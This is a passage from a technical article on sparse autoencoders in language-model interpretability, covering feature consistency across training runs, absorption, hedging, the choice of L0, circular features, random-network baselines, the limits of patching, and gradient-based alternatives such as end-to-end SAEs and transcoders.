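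The teams do disagree about what happens to individual latents. Leask and colleagues expect larger SAEs to contain more combinations, while Peng and colleagues expect combinations to separate into true features once an SAE has enough latents and enough of them can be active. Their experiments differed in L0, the average number of latents active at once. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, L0 stayed at about 43 as the number of latents rose from 3,072 to 98,304. Peng and colleagues raised L0 from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. By their account, too low an L0 would encourage an SAE to combine features, so both teams could be right about their own SAEs.

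The activations also differed. A text embedding summarises a whole text, while the residual stream has a vector for every token and carries information that later layers need. Peng and colleagues call testing their predictions on residual streams a natural next step. Until someone does, their results give little reason to expect the same persistence inside a language model. The theory also makes it easy to explain any feature that fails to recur as too rare. The unstable features in GPT-2 were rarer, but if some of them are crowded into a subspace, a larger dictionary may not separate them.

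### Making runs agree

The simplest way to increase agreement is to choose a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work well at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
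| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The SAEs that reconstructed activations better were less consistent across runs. The same was true among TopK SAEs, where reducing L0 from 80 to 32 lowered the share of unstable features from 11.8% to 5.3% but lowered explained variance from 0.902 to 0.862. Giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little also reduced instability, but made reconstruction substantially worse.

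Combining several SAEs largely avoided this drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of SAEs with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, an SAE that started from these features explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs first, and it selects features for consistency, which doesn't make them correct. Some of the features became less consistent during training, which suggests that less stable directions can help with reconstruction.

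Other teams have tried tying each direction to examples in the data, making the latents learn in a fixed order, or training on text that the model itself generated. The inventors of the example-based method tested it on image models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

These comparisons all concern directions, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* also measures whether two SAEs use the same features for the same input. After matching the dictionaries, it divides the number of latents active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. For two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, this ratio averaged 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared latents when each SAE has 40 active. Their matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, so the SAEs looked more similar in their directions than in which latents were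 active for each input.

The paper makes three changes to TopK, adding them one at a time. The first allows negative coefficients. The second adds a penalty that pushes directions likely to be active together towards being perpendicular. The third replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines its coefficients over five steps.

| Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
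|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data with 4,096 random directions, separate runs of the version with all three changes found nearly the same features, with an overlap of 0.997 compared with 0.11 for TopK. The test favoured the new version because about half of the artificial coefficients were negative. An ordinary TopK SAE would have needed two latents per feature, or 8,192 in total, but it had only 4,096.

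On Pythia, most of the improvement came from allowing negative coefficients. The penalty raised the overlap on an image model from 0.52 to 0.59 but lowered it on Pythia. The full version reconstructed Pythia's activations best, and the sizes of its coefficients agreed better than TopK's, but its active latents overlapped slightly less. The paper's theorem guarantees agreement only as the error approaches zero, and an error of 0.148 is evidently still too large. The researchers suspect that training is the main obstacle, because the five-step encoder can represent better solutions than it finds.

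## What happens when concepts are nested, correlated or continuous?

Sparse methods work best when concepts occur in varied combinations, but many real concepts don't. Every labrador is a dog, "goalkeeper" usually comes with "football", and the days of the week form a cycle. Each of these patterns can cause an SAE to learn a misleading dictionary, even if the dictionary reconstructs the activations well.

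### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This split does little harm, because anyone who wants to detect both can combine the two latents.

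Absorption is harder to notice. The broad latent seems to have a clear meaning, but it is inactive on some inputs where it should be active, because a narrower latent represents the broad feature instead. For example, suppose "starts with S" has direction f₁ and the word "short" has a perpendicular direction f₂, each with coefficient 1 whenever it is present. A quarter of inputs start with S, and 5% of inputs are the word "short", whose activation vector is f₁ + f₂. An SAE can keep the two directions in separate latents or merge f₁ into the latent for "short".

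| | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the dictionary | f₁ and f₂ | f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| Active latents for "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Active latents for other S words | 1 | 1 |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of coefficients | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the merged one is sparser, whether we count active latents or add up their coefficients. A simple encoder can compute the merged dictionary's activations. If the activation of the "starts with S" latent is the dot product of the input with f₁ − f₂, it is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

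Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with these frequencies and two further features. When all four features were independent, the SAE recovered them. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the merged solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

Merging is exact only if the two coefficients keep the same ratio. We can always write

c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ = (c₁ − c₂)f₁ + c₂(f₁ + f₂)

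but the broad latent can switch off without causing an error only if c₁ = c₂. Absorption should therefore be easiest with individual words, which probably produce much the same coefficients each time they appear.

The researchers found a real case in an SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Its "starts with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on the word "short", which had a latent of its own. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's similarity. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers asked Gemma for the word's first letter, switching off the "short" latent hurt the answer far more than switching off any other latent. If they first removed the S component from the latent's direction,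 switching it off had little effect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it requires the broad latent to be completely off and a single narrow latent to dominate. But absorption may be less common elsewhere, because these tests all involve spelling, where the token completely determines the broad concept. Absorption would matter most to someone using a latent to detect, for example, deception, because the latent could miss cases that have their own narrower latents.

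### What an optimal dictionary can't contain

Dorrell's optimality condition explains both splitting and absorption. It requires each feature to vary enough while another is off, so it rules out any pair of distinct features in which one is active only when the other is, such as "labrador" and "dog".

Splitting avoids the problem by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed. Absorption keeps a "dog" latent but restricts it to dogs whose breed has no latent. Either way, the latents become categories that never occur together, which the condition allows. The condition allows such categories to have any directions if at least half of all inputs belong to none of them.

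Dorrell checked 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no pair that broke the condition on the SAE's training data. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French Wikipedia, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active so widely that it fired wherever a latent for words meaning "as" or "like" did. SAE training would remove nested latents anyway, so their absence from an SAE doesn't show that the network has no nested concepts.

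The argument also suggests that splitting never ends. If an input contains two perpendicular features, each with coefficient 1, the coefficients add up to 2, but a single latent pointing along their sum needs a coefficient of only √2. With unlimited latents, the L1 penalty is therefore lowest when every direction in which an activation vector lies has its own latent. These results describe the best possible dictionary under an L1 penalty and ignore the limits of an SAE's encoder. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

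### Too few latents

In absorption, the SAE has a latent for each concept. When it has room for only one latent, it tends to learn a mixture of the two concepts, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They studied an SAE with a single latent, trained on data with two perpendicular features.

| When the second feature occurs | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
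| Independently of the first | The first feature only |
| Only with the first | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| More often with the first than without it | The first, plus some of the second unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Less often with the first than without it | The first, minus some of the second |

In the nested case, the second feature is present in 20% of the inputs that contain the first. If the latent points exactly along f₁, the average squared error on those inputs is 0.20. The best single direction is proportional to f₁ + 0.24f₂ and lowers the error to 0.15. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as one along f₁ would be.

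The negative mixture comes from the SAE's bias, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction. The bias includes a little of the missing feature to account for how often it occurs. If the missing feature is rarer than usual when the first feature is present, the latent can reduce the error by subtracting some of the missing feature.

Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion by asking which features an optimal dictionary can leave out. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", some of the labrador direction must end up in the dog latent, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. A missing feature leaves the dog latent unaffected only if the feature varies enough while that latent is off.

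To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training both these SAEs and copies without the extra latents. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, its direction should change once that feature gets its own latent. The old latents shifted along the new latents' directions more than along random ones. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

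Making an SAE smaller reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off within a single dictionary. Their first group of latents must reconstruct the activations on its own, which discourages absorption. But that group is effectively a very small SAE, so it hedges more. Changing how much each group counted in training improved the balance but did not eliminate either problem.

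### Too few active latents

Even an SAE with enough latents will mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Suppose two perpendicular features often occur together, each with coefficient 1, and an SAE without a bias can use only one latent per input. With the correct directions, the squared error is 1 for inputs with both features and 0 for inputs with one. If we tilt each direction 10 degrees towards the other, the error falls to 0.66 for inputs with both and rises to only 0.03 for inputs with one. The tilted directions therefore give a lower average error unless inputs with one feature are more than about 11 times as common as inputs with both.

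Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, proved that when an SAE's L0 is below the true average number of active features, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum. One of their experiments used five features, with two active on average and the first positively correlated with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, they each took on a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely appear together.

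A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, so comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would have led to rejecting the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low damaged all of them. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training found the right features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

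In a real model, nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign that latents were mixing features. Latents that share parts of the same features should point in more similar directions. In the 50-feature experiment, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing performance peaked near the same point. Since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, they concluded that most are too sparse.

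The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity stayed nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at choosing an exact one. In the spelling tests, the first-letter latents in the first half of Gemma were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50. Different latents may also need different L0 values, since at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed.

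The best L0 also seems to depend on the size of the dictionary. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of 25 worked well for most of their SAEs, although an average of 34 features were active per input. The SAEs were too small to hold every feature, so on a typical input some of the active features had no latent.

### Do lost broad features come back?

Dorrell's argument suggests that features keep splitting as an SAE grows, but Peng and colleagues predict that broad features lost to splitting will return as it grows further. They extended their recovery principle to families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The extended principle implies that, for the most common families, a large enough dictionary has a latent for the parent and one for each child. Each latent is active on nearly the same inputs as its feature,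 although its direction may differ from the true one.

They tested this on text embeddings using three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of 200,000 words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that identified it best in half the examples, then scored that latent on the other half. Average F1 scores were highest in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, at every level of all three hierarchies.

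Most SAEs in between also did well on average, but some broad features disappeared and came back. Recovery of the prefix "a" fell and then rose as the SAEs grew. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on words starting with each of four longer prefixes.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
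| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions were mixtures, such as 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction.

Peng and colleagues call the true features "atoms" and mixtures of them "molecules". Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one latent for these atoms learns a mixture of all three, which is active for any pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for every pet. With three, it can learn the atoms themselves. This could also explain polysemantic latents. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, each of which had its own latent in the largest SAE.

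This analysis describes the latents of smaller SAEs as combinations of latents from the largest one, so the largest SAE's latents look pure by construction. But separate evidence suggests that mixing decreases in larger SAEs. The median cosine similarity among the latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072.

The larger SAEs also had a higher L0. When the researchers gave the smaller ones the same L0 as the largest, the U shape disappeared. The SAEs may therefore have lost the prefix feature mainly because too few latents could be active, which fits the results in *Sparse but Wrong*.

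The two theories reach different conclusions partly because they treat sparsity differently. Dorrell's method penalizes every active latent, so merging two features always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues allow a fixed number of active latents without penalty, so merging has no benefit once that number is high enough. They also let a child's coefficient exceed its parent's, which prevents the exact merging that causes absorption. Words with fixed spellings may not vary this way inside a language model. It is not yet known whether a latent like "starts with S" would become reliable there with more latents and a higher L0, though the lower absorption rates at higher L0 are encouraging.

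### Days of the week on a circle

So far, each concept has had one direction and an amount along it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year as points on another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations that wrap around, such as finding the day two days after Saturday.

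If the days are evenly spaced, each is about 51 degrees from the next, and a day at angle θ has the vector

cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular. This is still a weighted sum of two directions, but the individual coefficients mean little. Going from Monday to Tuesday generally changes both, and any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would work equally well.

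An SAE with nonnegative coefficients could represent the circle with four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, with up to two active at a time. It could also use seven latents, one for each day, with only one active at a time. The second solution is sparser, and it also satisfies Dorrell's condition because the days are mutually exclusive. Researchers call it tiling because each latent covers one part of the shape.

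An SAE can tile a continuous concept, such as the hue of a colour, with any number of latents. If n evenly spaced latents cover a circle and only one is active at a time, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/n) times the vector's squared length. That is 19% of the squared length for 7 latents, 7% for 12 and less than 1% for 36. Extra latents keep improving the reconstruction even after the SAE has found the concept.

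### What existing SAEs do with curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. They found such shapes for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours, with similar values close together. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the shape, and the same group is active everywhere on it.
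- **Shattering:** different latents cover different parts of the shape, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

They first trained SAEs on artificial sums of four shapes, chosen from 48 that included circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with an L0 of about 4. With fewer active latents, they used the same latents for unrelated shapes, and with more, they used many redundant ones.

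For Llama, they trained five kinds of SAE, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with an L0 of 64 to 256. For each shape, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the selected latents together reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving even when there were many more latents than dimensions in the shape, so none of the SAE types captured the shapes compactly, and on average the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

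Individual latents still followed recognisable patterns. Most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit of a year, and so became active every ten years, and others that indicated the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these latents could label it correctly without realising that it was part of a timeline.

### A direction, a subspace or a curve?

A single direction is too small a unit for the days of the week. The plane containing the circle is a better candidate, because it holds all the information about the day and doesn't depend on a choice of axes. But the plane also contains points that match no day, such as the centre of the circle. The circle itself excludes these points and preserves the order of the days.

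Bhalla and colleagues argue for treating such shapes as the basic units. When they moved Llama's activations gradually from one typical value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of related outputs changed smoothly. This suggests that positions between the values affect the model's output, but it isn't clear evidence for the curve over the plane. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days is still 90% as far from the centre as the days are. Moving between opposite points on the circle would be a better test, because a straight path would go through the centre.

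Their view could also explain why steering with one latent often works badly. Adding more and more of a "Wednesday" latent pushes the activation off the circle and into a region the model may never use. Different tilings of the same shape can be equally good, which may be one reason separate runs find different latents.

Peng and colleagues think that curves are compatible with atoms. They show that correlations in when features are active can produce a curve even if the features' directions are unrelated, and that small sets of latents recover the shapes formed by dates and colours. But reconstructing a curve from a few latents doesn't show that those latents are more fundamental than the curve. For the days of the week, there is evidence that models calculate with the circle, so at least the plane containing it is a more useful unit than any single direction in that plane.

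### Finding groups of latents

If a concept is spread over many latents, one way to find the whole group is to cluster latents with similar directions, but this can miss some members. For example, if each day of the week has its own latent and their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but days three steps apart have a similarity of −0.90. If the group instead captures the circle's plane with perpendicular directions, the similarity is zero.

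Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together. They fitted an Ising model, originally developed in physics to describe magnets. For each latent i, let s_i be 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives a pattern of active latents a probability proportional to

exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum covers every pair of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active. J_ij measures how strongly latents i and j tend to be active together or apart, after accounting for all the others. Capture should give mostly positive values of J within a group, shattering should give strongly negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture. A strong link of either sign is therefore a reason to put two latents in the same group.

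The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity between directions did not separate them. The test was small, and they had chosen the latents because these were already known to reconstruct the shapes well.

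The method found groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias when it was applied to a whole SAE without labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. But many latents respond to more than one concept, which makes the groups less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues therefore consider the method unreliable and see it as a workaround until decomposition methods can search for curved shapes directly.

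## Can activations alone show which features the network uses?

Most of the methods described so far use the activations of a single layer and leave out the weights that process them next. Some structure in a layer's activations makes no difference to what the network computes, and some structure in the computation doesn't show up in any single layer's activations. A method that uses only activations is therefore likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. In the coloured shapes example, the same activations could feed two quite different next layers. Three more cases show how general the problem is.

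### Patterns the network doesn't use

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and adds a function of x to a function of y. In all of its data, the points (x, y) happen to lie on a winding curve. The network doesn't use this fact, and would process x and y the same way if a point lay off the curve. An SAE trained on the activations can still cover the curve with latents that are each active on one short stretch. These latents describe the data correctly and may be easy to label, but they don't correspond to anything in the network.

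Real text contains far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use. Many of these regularities carry over into the activations, because the network computes the activations from the text. A complete description of a layer's activations could therefore be more complicated than a complete description of the network.

The network may divide up a curve differently from the SAE. For example, an SAE might use 500 latents to cover a curve that winds through ten dimensions, while the later layers respond to only 100 directions. Those 100 would be spread thinly along most of the curve but packed closely in a few stretches where small differences affect the output. Both dictionaries are sparse and approximate the curve, but most of their directions won't match. We can learn from the recorded vectors where the points are and how common each stretch is, but not which stretches matter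 to the later layers, so more data or a larger SAE would not help.

### By-products of a computation

The third case arises because a network often needs several neurons to compute one thing. For example, suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and an output adds them with weights 1, 2 and 2. The output is exactly x² when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 2) | Output |
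|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The output depends only on the dot product of the activation vector with (1, 2, 2), so the network uses a single direction, (1, 2, 2)/3. Adding a vector perpendicular to that direction, such as (2, −1, 0) or (0, 1, −1), would not change the output.

Nothing in the activations indicates this. If we apply SVD to the vectors for x = 1, 2 and 3, the top direction is about (0.85, 0.50, 0.19). It accounts for 97% of the total squared length, but its cosine similarity to the direction the network reads is only 0.74. The other two singular directions have similarities of 0.66 and 0.11 (ignoring sign). An SAE could reconstruct the three vectors perfectly with one latent for each value of x, but the latents' directions have similarities of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.80 to the direction the network reads.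 Someone who labelled these latents would conclude that the layer represents whether x is 1, 2 or 3, and would miss that it computes a square.

In this example, we could look at the output weights, but that is much harder in a layer that computes many things at once. Suppose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Giving each function a separate subspace would take 800,000 dimensions, so the subspaces must overlap heavily. Perhaps only one direction in each subspace affects the later layers. An SAE can't distinguish these directions from the by-products, which may also look meaningful because they are active whenever the function is in use. We might end up with many latents whose labels almost fit and whose effects on the next layer seem very complicated.

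### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

These three cases are thought experiments, but researchers can test part of the argument by training SAEs on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any pattern an SAE finds in them must come from the text or the architecture.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several altered versions:

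- In two versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. One of these kept the trained token embeddings, which are the vectors the model starts from, and the other randomised them too.
- A third version was the model as it stood before any training.
- As a control, they took the trained model and gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

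The automated interpretability score measured how well a language model could judge, from a latent's description, whether highlighted tokens activated it. In the largest model, scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while scores for the control were close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as those of the trained one. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

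Sparse structure can survive random weights. If the activation vectors are A = CF, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives AW = C(FW), which changes the directions but leaves the coefficients in C as sparse as before. Even with random embeddings, a token starts from the same vector every time it appears, so an SAE can find latents for particular tokens. The control removes this regularity, which is presumably why its scores collapsed. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser than they were, but did not determine which effect matters more.

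They did find that trained and random networks differ in the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. This entropy is low if the latent responds to one or two tokens and high if it responds to many. In trained networks, it rose from layer to layer, as we'd expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it stayed low. Comparing runs with different seeds also helps, since most of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in a random GPT-2 did not reappear.

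Heap and colleagues note that SAEs may still find more in trained networks than in random ones. In chess models, where the relevant concepts may not be sparse in the input, Karvonen and co-workers found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A latent for a single token may also be correct, because a trained network may well use the token's identity. But we can't infer that the network learned to use a latent just because the latent is interpretable.

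### Can we test each direction by changing it?

One could reply that we don't need to get the features right on the first attempt, because interventions would identify many patterns that the network doesn't use.

Interventions are less good at ruling out a direction that is only partly right. In the x² example, moving the activations one unit along the top singular direction changes the output by 2.2, compared with 3 for the correct direction, so the top singular direction would pass most tests even though it is wrong.

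A direction can also pass a patching test when the network doesn't use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this can happen with subspace patching, in which researchers run a network on two inputs and replace part of the first input's activation vector, such as its component along a direction v, with the same part from the second. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the activation vectors are (0, 0) for the first input and (2, 0) for the second. The next layer uses only the second coordinate, which is always zero. The first coordinate varies but doesn't affect anything, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies.

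The dot products of the two vectors with v = (1, 1)/√2 are 0 and √2, so patching along v adds √2 times v to the first vector and gives (1, 1). This changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Replacing the entire vector with (2, 0) would have had no effect, even though the patch makes it look as though v carries the difference between the inputs. Checking for unusually large activations wouldn't reveal the problem, because (1, 1) is shorter than (2, 0).

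This can happen in real language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares effects that Makelov and co-authors measured on a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Patching an illusory direction in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block slightly increased it (−8% on the same scale). Comparing a direction with the whole state is a useful check, but it isn't decisive, because a direction that Makelov and co-authors considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. Wu and co-authors have replied that effects classed as illusory can still be meaningful.

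Interventions are also limited because the best direction for reading a feature may not be the best one for changing it. In the earlier example with cat along (1, 0) and happy along (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) reads the cat coefficient exactly. But if we add this probe to an activation vector to make the text more about cats, the happy reading falls by 0.94. Adding (1, 0) instead raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged, but (1, 0) is a poor probe, as we saw. A direction that is perfect for probing or steering could therefore fail a test of the other. With more features than dimensions, there may be no direction that does either job exactly.

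### Is it only a question of granularity?

Another reply is that SAEs find the right information but divide it into different features than the network does. For example, an SAE might find "red square" where the network uses "red". In the x² example, we could work out how much each of the three latents adds to the output and recover the values 1, 4 and 9. The latents are active whenever the network computes the square, so they aren't misleading about when the computation takes place.

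This is true, but we used the output weights to recover the square, and we could have done the same with the raw neurons. The reply is a good defence of SAEs as a way to find which concepts a layer represents, but a weaker defence of SAEs as a way to find how the network computes. With thousands of overlapping functions, putting the pieces together might be as hard as the original problem. Nobody has established how often real networks are like this.

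A more modest reply is that activations are a sensible place to start. The activation vectors at one layer, taken over all the tokens, contain all the information available to the later layers. They also connect the computation to the world. We can't learn what A and B are from the weights of a classifier that separates them, and we need to know this to judge whether the classifier is safe. This reply is compatible with the three cases, which imply only that an analysis has to include the later computation at some point, either while choosing the features or afterwards.

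### Adding gradients and later layers

Several methods use information beyond the recorded activations to choose the features. They differ in what information they add and in which of the three cases they can handle.

| Method | What it adds | Unused patterns | Curves cut differently | By-products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | The network's final output | Partly | Partly | Yes, for x² |
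| Local Interaction Basis | Gradients from the next layer | Yes | No | Yes, for x² |
| Transcoder | The output of the MLP block | No | Partly | Partly |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights | In principle | In principle | In principle |

An end-to-end SAE has the same structure as an ordinary one but is trained to preserve the network's predictions rather than its activations. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the network, ran the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and compared the final predictions with the original ones. The training loss was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, plus the usual L1 penalty. Errors in reconstructing the activations increase this loss only if they change the predictions.

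For x², this is enough to find the right direction. A latent with direction d and coefficient c adds c times the dot product of d and (1, 2, 2) to the output. Among directions of length one, (1, 2, 2)/3 has the largest dot product, 3. It therefore produces x² with the smallest coefficient, x²/3, which gives the lowest L1 penalty.

In the plain version, the reconstruction might lead to the right prediction through different computations in the later layers, so Braun and colleagues tried a second version that also has to reproduce the activations of all later layers. They compared three SAEs for the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, chosen because they raised the prediction loss by similar amounts.

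| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the SAEs trained to match the network's output, which suggests that it uses many of them for details that hardly affect the predictions. The output-trained SAEs had latents that were at least as interpretable in most comparisons, though training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Those trained only to match the output found quite different features with different seeds, and they changed the later activations much more than the ordinary SAE did. Those also trained to reconstruct the later activations were consistent across seeds and kept these activations about as accurate as the ordinary SAE did. Matching the output therefore isn't enough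 by itself to single out one dictionary.

End-to-end training removes directions that have no effect on the output, but it only partly solves the problem of the winding curve in x and y. The later layers still need both numbers, and a latent for each stretch of the curve supplies both while keeping L0 at 1. For the curve in ten dimensions, training makes the SAE represent the curve in more detail where the output is sensitive, but the SAE may still divide the curve at different points from the network.

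The Local Interaction Basis drops sparsity and uses gradients instead. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, start at the last layer and work backwards:

1. Apply PCA to a layer's activations, drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to have variance 1.
2. For every input, calculate how strongly each remaining direction affects each feature of the next layer. These gradients form a large matrix.
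3. Apply SVD to this matrix, drop the directions with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

In the x² example, the gradient of the output is (1, 2, 2) for every input, so the method keeps one feature, whose value tracks x². The method also doesn't reward sparse activity, so nothing pushes it to split the curve in x and y into stretches. But it can't find more features than dimensions, so it can't recover the 100 directions in ten dimensions or the 80,000 overlapping functions.

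The method did well on small networks. In the middle layer of five transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, PCA gave about 14 directions across the five models that seemed irrelevant to the output, and the new method gave three. In a simple image classifier, the new method put the distinction between animals and vehicles almost entirely in one direction per layer, where PCA spread it over several. Setting this direction to the value typical of the correct category raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the direction did carry the distinction.

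On GPT-2 Small, the method showed little improvement over PCA. Removing 80% to 95% of the interactions between features in adjacent layers raised the loss by no more than 0.1, but this was also true of PCA directions. The features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA, and the researchers judged SAE latents clearer than either. Superposition is one possible explanation, since the method assumes there isn't any.

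Transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLP blocks, predict a block's output from its input. They don't have to reconstruct the neurons in between, so they don't need to represent by-products that don't affect the block's output. But a transcoder with ReLU latents would still need several of them to produce x² from x, much like the three neurons. And if a block only rotates the plane that contains the curve in x and y, a transcoder can learn one latent for each stretch of the curve and predict the rotated stretch from it. The block's inputs and outputs don't show that the network makes no use of the curve.

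### Decomposing the weights

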